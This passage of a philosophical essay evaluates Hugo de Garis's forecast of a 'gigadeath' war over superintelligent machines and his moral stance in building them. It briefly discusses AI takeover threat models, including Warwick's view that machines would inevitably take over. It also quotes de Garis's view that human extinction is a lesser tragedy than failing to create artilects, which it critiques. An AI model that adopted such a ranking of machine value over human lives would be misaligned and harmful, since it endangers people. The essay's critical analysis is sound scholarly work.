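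Hans Moravec, an American roboticist, also imagined advanced AI leaving a cautious Earth behind, but he expected things to stay calm for a while. According to Finney (1997), in a mailing list post titled *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Moravec thought the AIs in space would leave the Earth alone while their abilities matured, whereas de Garis thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists and try to destroy them.

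In 2008 de Garis moved the war to Earth and gave it a more convincing cause, the Terrans' need to strike before artilects exist. Their chances of winning fall with every year of progress, and the Cosmists' preparations give them another reason to hurry. Historians recognise this kind of thinking from cases such as 1914, when some German leaders wanted a war soon because they feared that Russia would be too strong to fight in a few years.

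But a closing window is a reason to attack only if the attack will probably succeed. If the Cosmists can retaliate by killing billions, a Terran strike would destroy the people it was supposed to save, and the Terrans would do better to bargain, inspect laboratories or sabotage them. In de Garis's story, the Terrans fail to see this. The Cosmists follow their arguments closely and prepare for the strike, and the Terrans, who planned for millions of deaths, cause billions. Governments have made mistakes as bad as this, so it could happen, but it is far from inevitable.

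In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that any such war would be about religion, money and national pride, not directly about artilects. He found de Garis's politics much less convincing than his science. But he accepted that the dilemma was real, and expected the dispute between supporters and opponents of AI to become a huge part of public life, mixed with more familiar conflicts. This seems about right, since de Garis's own story already includes a rivalry between the United States and China, and it is easier to imagine those two countries fighting a war partly over AI than Cosmists and Terrans fighting one across every border.

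De Garis expected assassinations and sabotage before the war itself. Threats or attacks against AI developers would fit that early stage, but many political causes attract a few violent people without leading to war. Such attacks would be better evidence for his forecast if organised movements or governments backed them.

### The death-toll graph

De Garis took his figure of billions of deaths from a graph in the 2008 paper. He plotted the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million, the Second World War at 50 to 100 million and the artilect war at "billions". The last point is the forecast itself, so the evidence consists of the three earlier wars.

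He didn't publish a calculation, but one is easy to supply. Suppose that the death toll of major wars grows exponentially, from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945. It then doubles about every 21 years. Over the 145 years from 1945 to 2090, it grows by a factor of about 123, to about 9 billion. So the extrapolation does produce gigadeath, with more deaths than there are people alive today.

The result depends heavily on the first number. One million is low for the Napoleonic Wars, which many historians think killed several million people. If the curve starts at 5 million, it reaches only about 1.5 billion in 2090.

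De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864 that killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. On the curve that starts at 1 million, a major war ending in 1864 should have killed about 5 million. A curve drawn from 20 million in 1864 to 75 million in 1945 reaches about 800 million in 2090, which would be an unprecedented death toll but less than the billions he predicted.

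| Starting point of the curve | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| 1 million in 1815 | about 9 billion |
| 5 million in 1815 | about 1.5 billion |
| 20 million in 1864 | about 800 million |

All three curves pass through 75 million in 1945.

A worse problem is that, on the steepest curve, a major war in 2025 would have killed about a billion people, yet no war since 1945 has killed even a tenth as many as the Second World War. De Garis could answer that his figure applies only to major wars, and that none of these was one in his sense. But then the graph could at most help to estimate how many people would die in a major war, not whether one will happen.

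Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied both questions with far more data, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Most wars are fairly small and a very few are enormous, so the biggest can easily seem to form a trend when they don't. Clauset found that the record was consistent with no lasting change in how often wars begin or how large they get. In his model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, which implies roughly a 5% chance in any one century.

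This estimate has its own weaknesses. It extends the pattern far beyond any war that has happened, it counts only deaths in battle, and it is based on past wars, so it can't reflect a new cause such as artilects. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) used about 2,000 years of data and also found no particular trend in the timing of the largest conflicts. But they calculated that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the average in the historical record, because the worst possible wars are so rare that most of them have not occurred yet. This supports de Garis's prediction a little. A war on the scale he described isn't absurd, and 5% a century is alarming, but it is nowhere near "almost certain".

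He could argue without the graph that a world war late this century could kill billions, because nuclear weapons may already make that possible and he expected people to invent worse ones. But he also needed a good reason to think that the war would happen, and no list of past death tolls could provide one.

### Would there be time for a war?

De Garis wrote in 2001 that one reader's objection had made him think more than any other. The reader argued that if machines go very quickly from slightly intelligent to far more intelligent than people, artilects will exist before anyone has time to form Cosmist and Terran parties, let alone arm them.

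De Garis accepted the logic. He used the term "climbing time" for the number of years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. He conceded that if the climbing time was less than about five years, there would be no artilect war, though there might be a war between humans and artilects, which the humans would have no chance of winning. He thought the public and governments would need only five to ten years to react.

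He expected them to have longer. He thought the climb would not begin before 2030 and would take at least 10 years, probably much more. He doubted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2050, 50 years away. He thought researchers would have to work out the brain one piece at a time and build each piece into a machine before moving on to the next. He admitted that he might be wrong about this.

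By 2026 the slow timetable looked doubtful, because AI had improved rapidly without relying on advances in neuroscience. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) described a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human experts by late 2027. If that happens, and if the climb began in late 2022, when ChatGPT brought conversational AI to a mass public, the climbing time is about five years, which is de Garis's limit. If the climb began in 2012, when neural networks suddenly improved at recognising images, the climbing time is about 15 years. De Garis never defined "first signs" precisely enough to settle which starting date to use.

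While a professor at Xiamen, he told Bayley in an interview for Motherboard that he rejected the *Terminator* scenario of humans against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. The polls suggest he was right about the alarm. But people can tell a pollster they are worried long before they are organised enough to fight, and the war he predicted requires two organised armies.

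Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher, described a different danger, one that doesn't require a war between humans first. In his book *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would become more intelligent than humans and almost inevitably take over, because commerce and arms races would keep pushing the technology forward. If progress is fast, Warwick's danger is the more relevant one, so even the best objection to the artilect war is not very reassuring.

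In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against the idea that robots would replace humans as the dominant form of life. He called such ideas "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously. Even if he was right about the robots, de Garis's war could still happen, because the Terrans fight out of fear of a takeover, whether or not the danger is real.

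### How sure was he?

De Garis's confidence varied a good deal, sometimes within one text. He sounded surest in the February 2001 essay, where he wrote, "I see no way out of a gigadeath artilect war".

The book text of the same year begins with the "almost certain" war but becomes more cautious. In the glossary, de Garis writes that the dispute will "very probably" lead to a major war, which "may" kill billions of people. He answers the charge that his warnings could bring the war closer by saying that "it is not certain that this would happen". The wording of the 2008 paper is just as mixed. He told Bayley that there would "very possibly" be a world war, and that a major war late in the century "could" kill billions.

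His statements show no clear trend toward more or less certainty over time. "Almost certain" and "not certain" are compatible, since a person who thinks something 95% likely could use both. But "may" and "very possibly" are much weaker, and he gave no new evidence that would explain the change. The fairest reading is that he thought the war more likely than not for most of this period, and had no settled number in mind.

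A careful reader in 2001 could reasonably have put the chance far lower. That affects how seriously other people should have taken the prediction, but matters much less for judging his decision to go on building. Suppose an engineer opens a bridge that he believes will probably collapse. Even if his calculations are wrong and the bridge is sound, he was still willing to let drivers cross it. Whether someone is reckless depends on the risks he believes he is taking with other people, and de Garis, by his own account, believed his forecast enough to lie awake at night over it.

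A weak forecast still leaves some danger. A 1% chance of a war that kills two billion people means 20 million deaths on average. De Garis's own contribution to that risk may have been tiny, and he had arguments for thinking so. But he could not defend himself by saying his forecast was bad, because he never stopped making it.

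## Was it hypocritical to warn of the machines and go on building them?

In the 2001 text of *The Artilect War*, de Garis printed and answered objections from readers. He headed the eighth "Aren't you a hypocrite!?" He then quoted a mocking item from the Crypt Newsletter, whose writer called him a "bona fide technoquack" who went on CNN to warn of a robot war that he was about to set in motion. The writer noted that de Garis also wanted a ghostwriter and a Hollywood agent, and joked that he would prefer to finish the screenplay before the end of humanity. De Garis added the word "hypocrite", which doesn't appear in the item, because people often asked him why he was researching early artilects if he feared that later ones might exterminate everybody.

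His friends had already called him a hypocrite, for a different reason. For about ten years he had presented the Cosmist and Terran cases evenly, until they objected that he expected humanity to choose a side but would not choose one himself. He thought the criticism was fair and chose Cosmism. That satisfied his friends, but it made the newer charge of hypocrisy harder to answer, because he was now warning people about machines he openly wanted.

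### His reply

De Garis called his answer "rather tortured", and it changes direction several times. He admits that he is ultimately a Cosmist, but denies being the fanatical kind who could calmly say, "I would sacrifice a billion human lives for one advanced artilect". He says that whether it would be more consistent to stop the research depends on whether the researcher is a Cosmist or a Terran. As a Cosmist, he regards the idea of an immortal machine exploring the universe as a religion. But he has enough sympathy with the Terrans to think that the public should know what is coming and choose for itself.

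He then admits that he feels uncomfortable. Part of him reasons that if every brain builder stopped work, there would be no artilects to cause the problem. He compares himself with the physicists who built nuclear weapons, and observes that too many of them had qualms only after the bombs had fallen. De Garis deserves some credit for having his qualms in advance, but he could therefore never say, as some of the physicists could, that he had not thought about the consequences in time.

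The reply ends with the question that he said tortured him most, which was whether he would continue artilect research if he were certain that it would eventually lead to billions of deaths. He says that the case is hypothetical, that his thoughts may change as he gets older, and that he would need to search his heart to see how attached he was to the Cosmist dream. Part of him thinks that humanity is tiny and the universe is indifferent to it, and that part "would choose for the pushing ahead in building the artilect". But he is also human, and he finds the idea of billions of people dying for the dream "totally repulsive". He doesn't decide between the two, and thinks that he and the rest of humanity will just have to "learn to live with this horrific moral dilemma".

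The case was less hypothetical than he suggested, since the same book opens by calling a major war "almost certain". Most people would also think that the certain death of billions is reason enough to stop. De Garis could safely have given the reassuring answer, because nobody could have tested it, and that he didn't is some evidence that he was reporting what he really thought. His view is still alarming, because he named no death toll, however large or certain, at which he would stop.

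### Did he pretend?

A man who builds what he warns about might be faking his fear, breaking a rule he sets for others, giving in to temptation against his better judgement, or wanting two things he can't have together. People use "hypocrite" for all of these, but the first three are different faults, and the last may not be one.

The oldest meaning of hypocrisy is pretence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), the word comes from Greek words for acting a part, and one long tradition sees hypocrites as people who advocate principles they don't hold in order to mislead or manipulate others. *The Character of the Hypocrite* defines hypocrisy as trying to gain an advantage wrongly by keeping one standard in private and another in public.

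De Garis told his readers about the split that seems to make him a hypocrite under that definition. "So publicly I'm Terran," he wrote in a book for the public, and two sentences later, "Privately I'm Cosmist." In the same book, he hoped to be the "prophet" of the Cosmist dream. By "publicly Terran" he meant that he was raising the alarm, which he could do sincerely while still wanting the machines. His openness counts against the charge of hypocrisy because the kind of double standard the definition describes works only if the audience doesn't know about it.

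The newsletter also hinted that he was after a film deal. He didn't address this in his reply, but in the glossary he explains that he had joined a small company, Artilect Productions, because he thought a Hollywood film would be the most effective way to spread the warning. He no doubt enjoyed publicity, but he could still have been frightened.

His answer to the previous reader, a former reporter, is harder to defend. The reader suggested that too many horror stories might lead to a ban on AI research, and asked what that would do to the brain project. De Garis thought this was good advice. "Like a reed I bend with the wind enough not to be snapped off," he wrote, so that his work could continue. If public opinion became too negative, he would "perhaps" tone the warnings down a bit. Yet he had said that he was warning people so that they could stop the Cosmists if they wanted to. He was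 now considering softening the warning as soon as it began to work, to protect his own laboratory. It would have been hypocritical to do this secretly, but he announced the possibility in print, and his later statements show no steady softening.

### Did he break his own rule?

In *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". But "brain building may destroy the world" and "I build brains" can both be true, so they don't contradict each other. To show that he acted inconsistently, a critic has to find something de Garis said people ought to do but didn't do himself.

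De Garis kept building the machines he warned about, but he never asked anyone to stop. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) gives the example of a parent who smokes and scolds a child for smoking. De Garis was more like a smoker who warns everyone that cigarettes may kill them but says he wouldn't ban smoking yet. He thought it was too early to halt research that would produce useful robots for decades before it produced anything dangerous. He may have been wrong about that, but according to the same paper, a person who sincerely believes that a rule doesn't apply to his case is not a hypocrite merely because the belief is false.

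De Garis asked brain builders to warn the public, and he did so constantly himself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a second tradition, in which hypocrisy is mainly a matter of seeking exceptions for oneself. De Garis claimed no such exception, since he thought his colleagues could go on working too.

A better case against him draws on a paper about hypocrisy. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* argues that any moral claim commits the speaker to a general one, and that hypocrites don't always act from narrow self-interest. If that is right, de Garis's honesty and idealism don't automatically clear him. His central moral claim was that humanity should be free to decide whether to build artilects, which implies that nobody should take that choice away. But he also expected the brain-building industry to become almost unstoppable, and the artificial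 brains he and his colleagues were developing to lead to simple artilects and then to advanced ones.

So he was trying to start the industry that, by his own account, would make the choice very hard to exercise. Later, in China, he urged the government to build one on a national scale. His modules worked too poorly to make much difference to anybody's choices, but he had intended them to work well. This was inconsistent, and he never dealt with it properly. He answered that the warnings would give people time, but that helps only if the public becomes alarmed faster than the industry becomes powerful.

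### The two statements of 2001

De Garis also said things about the value of human life that are hard to reconcile. In his February 2001 essay, he wrote that he would consider human extinction a lesser tragedy than the failure to create artilects. He conceded that this sounded monstrous, "and it is, in human terms". But he thought that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so preventing its creation would be far worse.

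In the book text of the same year, he says he is "certainly not one" of the extremists who could calmly trade a billion lives for one artilect. Elsewhere in the book, he says that "diehard Cosmists" value one artilect as much as a trillion trillion people, a trillionth of the number in his essay.

If one artilect is worth a trillion trillion trillion people, a billion lives come to one part in a billion billion billion of its value. Anyone who used that figure to make decisions would readily accept the trade that de Garis rejected.

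De Garis might have been denying only that he would be calm about the trade. He wrote that he was not the type who could say such a thing "with equanimity", but he could make the trade and feel terrible about it. This reading removes the conflict, but it also makes his denial much less reassuring, because the billion people would still die and he would differ from the fanatic only in how he felt about it.

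A more generous reading separates ranking outcomes from acting on the ranking, but it doesn't fit how de Garis discussed the certain deaths of billions. Most people think that five deaths are worse than one, but they don't think a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Similarly, de Garis could coherently believe that a universe without artilects would be worse than a universe without humans, and still refuse to kill anyone to create artilects. In that discussion, though, his Cosmist side moves straight from the insignificance of humanity to pushing ahead. Only disgust holds him back, and he doesn't mention any principle that forbids it.

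The two statements can therefore both be true, but only if the denial means less than a reader would assume. De Garis is franker in the essay. Someone who read only the book would have thought his values milder than they were, although he may have felt differently on different days. Whether he described his belief in the artilect's worth consistently is a separate question from whether an artilect could be worth so much.

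### Weakness of will or ambivalence?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson defined weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while believing that an alternative is open and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*, 2008). De Garis built his machines intentionally and knew that he could stop, but he did not judge that stopping would be better. In the book, he asked himself whether he should stop his brain building now and answered, "No. I don't think so." He may have talked himself into that judgement because he wanted it to be true, but he doesn't seem to have acted against it.

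De Garis sometimes sounded like an addict. He wrote of the "hypnotic pull" of advanced artilects, as if he weren't choosing very freely. *Ambivalence* (Swindell, 2010) explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between temptation and ambivalence. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want one. She is merely tempted, because she has taken a side against her own desire. An ambivalent person hasn't taken a side and is divided within herself. Unlike the smoker, de Garis was proud of his desire to build artilects and hoped that millions of people would come to share it.

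Swindell adds that people can also be ambivalent when they fully accept both of their desires but can't rank them. Her example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must either kill his daughter Iphigenia or fail his army. He accepts both his love for his daughter and his duty to his men, but he can't satisfy both. De Garis wanted artilects and wanted people to live, and he regarded both desires as his own. This seems to be what he meant when he called himself "schizophrenic", a word he used loosely for being torn.

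Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, use a stricter test. To be ambivalent, a person must want something, also want its opposite, and judge neither to be better. De Garis meets this test in his answer about certain deaths, but not in the February essay, where he had decided which tragedy was greater and said so plainly, though he felt awful about it.

Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence can be entirely reasonable, for example when two values can't be compared or when a situation is too complicated to judge. They discuss a person who both wants and doesn't want to have a child, and who would be missing something if she felt only one of these desires. De Garis could say the same of someone who felt no wonder at the thought of a godlike mind, or no horror at the thought of billions of deaths.

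But ambivalent people still have to act, and Feldman and Hazlett point out that acting doesn't resolve the ambivalence. Their simplest example is a person who can't decide whether to eat a delicious but unhealthy éclair. She would be risking her own health, whereas de Garis believed he was helping to put billions of other people at risk, and they had no say in his decision. Agamemnon's anguish was also real, but it didn't stop him from sacrificing his daughter.

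### Goertzel's praise

Goertzel saw contradictions in de Garis but admired him, and said, "We could use more mad scientists like this one." A colleague had asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and he answered that de Garis certainly wasn't. He praised de Garis's courage in confronting large scientific and moral issues directly, while most researchers kept to narrow problems and left the large issues to resolve themselves.

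Goertzel was not a neutral judge, since he was trying to build intelligent machines himself and later worked with de Garis on the China project. But he had said he found the war prediction unconvincing, so he wasn't praising de Garis for being right. The two were still arguing about it a quarter of a century later, when the Lifeboat Foundation (2026) carried a notice of a public conversation between them on whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species.

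Goertzel's praise of de Garis for talking about the danger is fair, because a researcher who builds dangerous machines and warns about them leaves everyone else better informed than one who builds them and says nothing. But de Garis could have given the same warnings without building the machines.

### The work itself

Experiments suggest that people judge hypocrites less harshly if they admit what they do. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes an online study of "honest hypocrites", who condemn a kind of behaviour but admit that they sometimes engage in it. Participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The admission removed the extra blame for hypocrisy but didn't make the behaviour itself acceptable.

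*Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* reaches a similar conclusion by argument. Suppose a gambler sincerely believes gambling is wrong and tells everyone about his own habit as a warning. He deceives nobody. If gambling is wrong, he does wrong by betting, but not because betting conflicts with his beliefs. If gambling is harmless, he is irrational but does nothing immoral. His warning may be good advice either way, although people have some reason to doubt a man who doesn't seem to follow his own advice.

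The same reasoning applies with more force to de Garis, because he could easily have escaped the charge of hypocrisy. He wrote that a true Cosmist would "keep quiet and just get on with my work". If he had done that, nobody could have accused him of inconsistency, but he would have built the same machines and run the same risks with other people's lives, so if the work was wrong, his silence would not have made it less so. To defend the work, he needed a reason he was entitled to take those risks, and the one he cared about most was the value of the artilects themselves.

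## Could the worth of artilects justify risking other people's lives?

De Garis's main argument for building artilects is that one would be worth vastly more than a human being, so never creating any would be a "cosmic tragedy", worse than human extinction.

In the 2001 book text, de Garis lists six arguments for Cosmism. Three of them, about human curiosity, the economy and the armed forces, are mostly predictions that people will build artilects whether or not they should. Two more are about what the builders would gain, which is a religion compatible with science and the awe of making gods. The one he thought strongest, the "Big Picture" argument, comes closest to explaining why artilects would matter. He argues that humans, who live for about 80 years beside one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, are too short-lived and too stupid to explore or understand much of the universe. An immortal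 artilect could do both for billions of years.

He added that the universe would not care if humanity disappeared. But the universe wouldn't care about artilects either, and a person doesn't matter less because the galaxy is large. De Garis needed another reason to think artilects would matter so much more than people, and he offered a story about bacteria.

### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis imagines an alien with godlike technology visiting the Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only living things. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell, which means there will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Ninth Symphony by Beethoven. De Garis asks whether that is a tragedy. He admits that the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria", since those creatures ate them in huge numbers. He then asks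 what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth will be if they wipe out billions of people, a question he thinks people are too dumb to answer.

The story does make it plausible that failing to create something can be a great loss. Many readers will feel that the alien destroyed something valuable, even though nobody would ever have existed to miss it. Some philosophers disagree, because a being that never exists can't be deprived of anything, but suppose that the readers are right.

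The comparison with artilects still fails in several ways. As far as anyone knows, bacteria feel nothing and have no plans, so the ones that larger creatures ate lost nothing they cared about. Bacteria also survived and still vastly outnumber all larger creatures. The alien stops evolution for ever, but a society that decides against artilects this century leaves later generations free to build them. And in the story Beethoven comes along as long as the alien leaves the Earth alone, whereas the Cosmists would have to interfere to produce artilects.

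In a closer parallel, the alien would find a planet full of thinking people and replace them with something cleverer, and far fewer readers would approve of that. De Garis could reply that the gap between artilects and people will be as wide as the one between people and bacteria, so human hopes and fears will count for as little as a bacterium's. But the existence of a greater mind doesn't make a person's pain trivial, just as human intelligence doesn't make a dog's pain trivial.

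De Garis also used bacteria to give the opposite impression. He told Bayley that he probably killed billions of them with every step across a carpet and didn't "give a damn", and that artilects might wipe people out just as carelessly. The interview alarms listeners because they imagine being the bacterium, while the book makes readers glad because they look back from Beethoven's side. Since the feeling depends on whose side one takes, the comparison gives no reason to take the artilects' side.

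### The arithmetic

De Garis's February 2001 essay gives a figure of a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) people for one artilect. He didn't do the calculation himself, but we can use this figure to work out what chance of success would justify the deaths. Suppose that an attempt to build an artilect is certain to kill 10 billion people (10^10) and has a chance p of succeeding. The average gain is p x 10^36 and the loss is 10^10, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever p is greater than 10^10 / 10^36 = 10^-26, which is slightly less than the chance of getting 86 heads in a row with a fair coin.

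| Assumed worth of one artilect, in human lives | Chance of success that outweighs 10 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | None, even if success is certain |
| 1 trillion | More than 1 in 100 |
| 10^24 (the figure in the book) | More than 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10^36 (the figure in the essay) | More than 1 in 100 trillion trillion |

With the last two figures, the artilect's assumed worth determines the result, and it hardly matters how likely the artilect is or how many people die. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which the infinite reward of heaven makes it sensible to bet on God however unlikely it is that God exists. It also has the same weakness, because anyone can pick a bigger number. A Terran could say that humanity's descendants, if they survive, will be worth 10^40 people, and the calculation would then favor not building the artilect.

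Averages are also a poor guide to a gamble that nobody can repeat. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a region that expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. The rule saves about 100 people a year because luck evens out over so many accidents, which can't happen with a single event such as a nuclear war or the end of humanity. With a 10^-26 chance of success, the builders would almost certainly kill 10 billion people and get nothing.

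A Cosmist can reasonably reply that de Garis didn't think artilects were a long shot. If the chance of success is 50%, an artilect only has to be worth 20 billion people for the sum to favour building it, which is a far more modest claim than 10^36. But the Cosmist would still have to justify the smaller number.

Given these huge figures, de Garis also has little reason to hurry. If an artilect will last a billion years, a century spent making it safer is one ten-millionth of its lifetime, while a world war could destroy the laboratories and kill the people who know how to build it. He could answer that delay gives the Terrans time to ban artilects for ever. Cosmists do face that risk, but they also risk a war before the first artilect exists, and he thought that war almost certain.

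### Why should worth follow speed?

The two figures for worth, 10^24 and 10^36, also appear in de Garis's 2008 paper as ratios of artilect speed to brain speed, for a hand-held machine and an asteroid-sized one. He never said that he based the worth on the speed, and in the essay where he values an artilect at 10^36 people, the speed ratio is 10^39. But he gave no other source for the figures.

De Garis came nearest to giving a reason in the book text, where he calculated how many human lives an artilect could "live" in a second. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, and a brain performing 10^16 bit flips a second performs roughly 10^25 in that time. An asteroid-sized artilect performing 10^55 bit flips a second would do the processing of about 10^30 lifetimes every second, and would pass 10^36 lifetimes in under 12 days. Because the machine would be immortal, its total would keep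 growing, so this way of counting doesn't give it a fixed worth.

It is also hard to see why processing should count as living. Nobody thinks that switching off one of the supercomputers that nearly matched the brain's speed in 2008 was like killing a person, and people who think quickly don't have a better claim to life than people who think slowly. A human life matters largely because of what it is like for the person living it, and a count of bit flips can't show that a machine experiences anything. De Garis expected artilects to be conscious, but even if they were, there would be no obvious reason to multiply their worth by their clock speed.

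A Cosmist could point out that nearly everyone values a human above a mouse and a mouse above a bacterium, and that differences in mental capacity seem to explain much of this. A mind far beyond the human one might then deserve to rank higher still. This is a serious argument that an artilect would be worth more than a human, but it doesn't show how many times more. De Garis made any specific multiple even harder to defend by insisting that people are too stupid to imagine what artilects would achieve. If that is true, people also can't judge how much those achievements would be worth. He put the word "worth" in quotation marks in both texts of 2001, so he may have meant the figures only as a vivid way of saying "enormously valuable". In that case, they can't be used to calculate whether artilects would justify the risk to human lives.

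### Imposing the risk

Even if de Garis was right about the value of artilects, he would still have to explain why he could risk other people's lives to create them. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, the first choice kills 0.9 people and the second kills 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights. People who only add up harms and benefits ignore who suffers the harms and who gets the benefits.

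The best Cosmist reply is that such limits no longer apply when the stakes are high enough. Many people who would never kill one person to save five might do it to save a million. A Cosmist could say that fussing about rights is absurd when 10^36 lives' worth of value is at stake. But the usual exceptions are for rescuing people who already exist and will otherwise die. Artilects don't exist yet, and killing people to create a new kind of being, however splendid, is much harder to justify.

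De Garis did not propose to kill anyone, of course. He accepted a risk that people would die, and everyone imposes some risk on others. If people had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, nobody could drive, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die in an accident. Hansson therefore treats it as a right that other considerations can sometimes override, and works through a series of rules to find out when:

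1. The total benefits must be greater than the risk. This lets one person suffer for another's profit.
2. The person at risk must gain more than she risks. This would stop car traffic and almost all technology.
3. As an alternative to the second rule, several people may share the same risk under an arrangement that benefits each of them. Drivers can then accept one another's driving.
4. The risk must belong to a wider social system that works to the person's advantage. A family may put up with fumes from a factory whose products it never buys, because other families put up with fumes from the factories that supply it.
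5. The system must also be fair. Otherwise a protected upper class could leave the dangerous work to people who are only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

De Garis's artilect easily passes the first rule if its own worth counts as a benefit. Hansson rejects that rule and settles on the fifth, under which exposing a person to a risk has to be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". An engineer would then have to justify the risk to each person exposed, and could not do so by saying that the machine is worth a trillion trillion trillion of her.

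The useful household robots that de Garis expected to come first might well meet the fifth rule, but people could have them without taking the last step to artilects. When a reader asked what benefit could justify the risk of that step, de Garis suggested the religious pull of creating godlike creatures, the creation of the next dominant species, a religion that scientists could believe in, and the hunger of many people to work on "the truly 'big things'". Most of these are benefits for Cosmists.

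*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. If Cosmists decided on their own to build artilects, they would receive most of the benefits de Garis listed, while billions of other people would share only the danger.

A Cosmist could argue better than de Garis did by promising everyone a share of the benefits. Artilects might cure cancer or stop people from ageing, and a dying patient could reasonably accept a large risk for that. This is probably the strongest case for imposing the risk, but it relies on what artilects could do for people, whereas de Garis thought they would be worth building even if they did nothing for people.

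De Garis had written a version of this objection himself. Under the heading "Cosmist Inconsideration", he has the Terrans ask how the Cosmists dare to risk Terran lives, and reject even an experiment on a distant planet because the artilects could come back. This is one of the Terrans' best rational arguments, but he introduces it as the emotional part of their case, written to "hit your gut", and treats it mainly as a sign of how much the two sides will hate each other.

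### Who should decide?

De Garis's wish to let humanity stop the Cosmists is hard to reconcile with his figures. If an artilect is worth 10^36 people, then lowering the chance of creating one by 10^-26 is as bad as killing 10 billion people, and a single alarming television interview could easily lower it by more than that. He gave the interviews anyway, so he evidently did not think that the worth of artilects entitled him to override everyone else, and that is to his credit.

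He was less clear about what kind of choice would be enough. He can't have meant that everyone must agree, because, as Hansson points out, such a rule would give everybody a veto over everybody else's car and coal fire. This helps the Cosmists, who could say that no great project has ever had unanimous consent. A majority vote would be the obvious alternative, and de Garis's lecture audiences had split about evenly. But the losing side might all die, along with children too young to vote, whereas people who lose a vote on speed limits can live with the result and try again.

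De Garis could answer that a ban also forces one group's wishes on another, because the Terrans would take away what Cosmists live for. He called the refusal to build artilects "deicide", the killing of gods. But artilects that were never built can't be killed, and the Cosmists would still be alive to argue for changing the law.

If humanity never decides together whether to build artilects, the most enthusiastic builder will decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this tends to go wrong even when everyone means well. They imagine 20 countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and all 20 get the cooler climate.

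In their model, each member of a group estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and acts alone if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that any one member mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 - (1 - p)^N. Suppose a project's true value is -1 and the errors are typically about 1. A single member then makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. In practice, the member with the highest estimate decides, and de Garis's estimate of 10^36 was extraordinarily high.

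Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasons, lower their estimates to allow for the likelihood that they are the group's optimists, or accept a group decision even if they disagree with it. They also see a problem with letting only the members capable of carrying out the project vote, since people who thought it was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. De Garis foresaw something similar in weapons laboratories. He expected alarmed researchers to resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists, and thought the laboratories might even favour Cosmists when hiring.

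The model doesn't fit de Garis perfectly, because he couldn't create an artilect by himself and his disagreement with the Terrans was mostly about values, where there may be no correct answer for estimates to miss. A Cosmist can also object that mavericks have made a great deal of progress despite their contemporaries' disapproval. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In one of the failures, Thomas Austin released a dozen or so rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. A similar mistake with artilects could be worse, because humanity might not survive it.

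The argument also applies to Terrans who act alone. In the same model, one person who can spoil a project for everybody will do so too often, so the argument doesn't support anyone who sabotages a laboratory on his own judgement.

### Recklessness and the choice of method

De Garis's profession gave him no special permission to take these risks. *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, by the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2003; not the Douglas who wrote with Bostrom), argues that being a scientist doesn't exempt anyone from the moral responsibilities everyone has. According to her later paper, *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), the predominant view in the second half of the twentieth century was that social responsibility conflicted with the freedom to do research, and only more recent statements of scientists' duties have tied the two together. De Garis was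 ahead of many colleagues in thinking that he had such responsibilities.

Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* describes two main ways a scientist can fail. A scientist who doesn't think about plausible unintended effects is negligent, and one who recognises them but does nothing about them is reckless. De Garis wasn't negligent, since he had described the danger before his project began. Recklessness is the more serious charge. In its fuller sense, it means knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk on others, so whether he was reckless depends on what he hoped to gain, what precautions he took and what else he could have done. A valuable goal can justify more risk, as when an ambulance runs a red light, but the driver still has to check for traffic.

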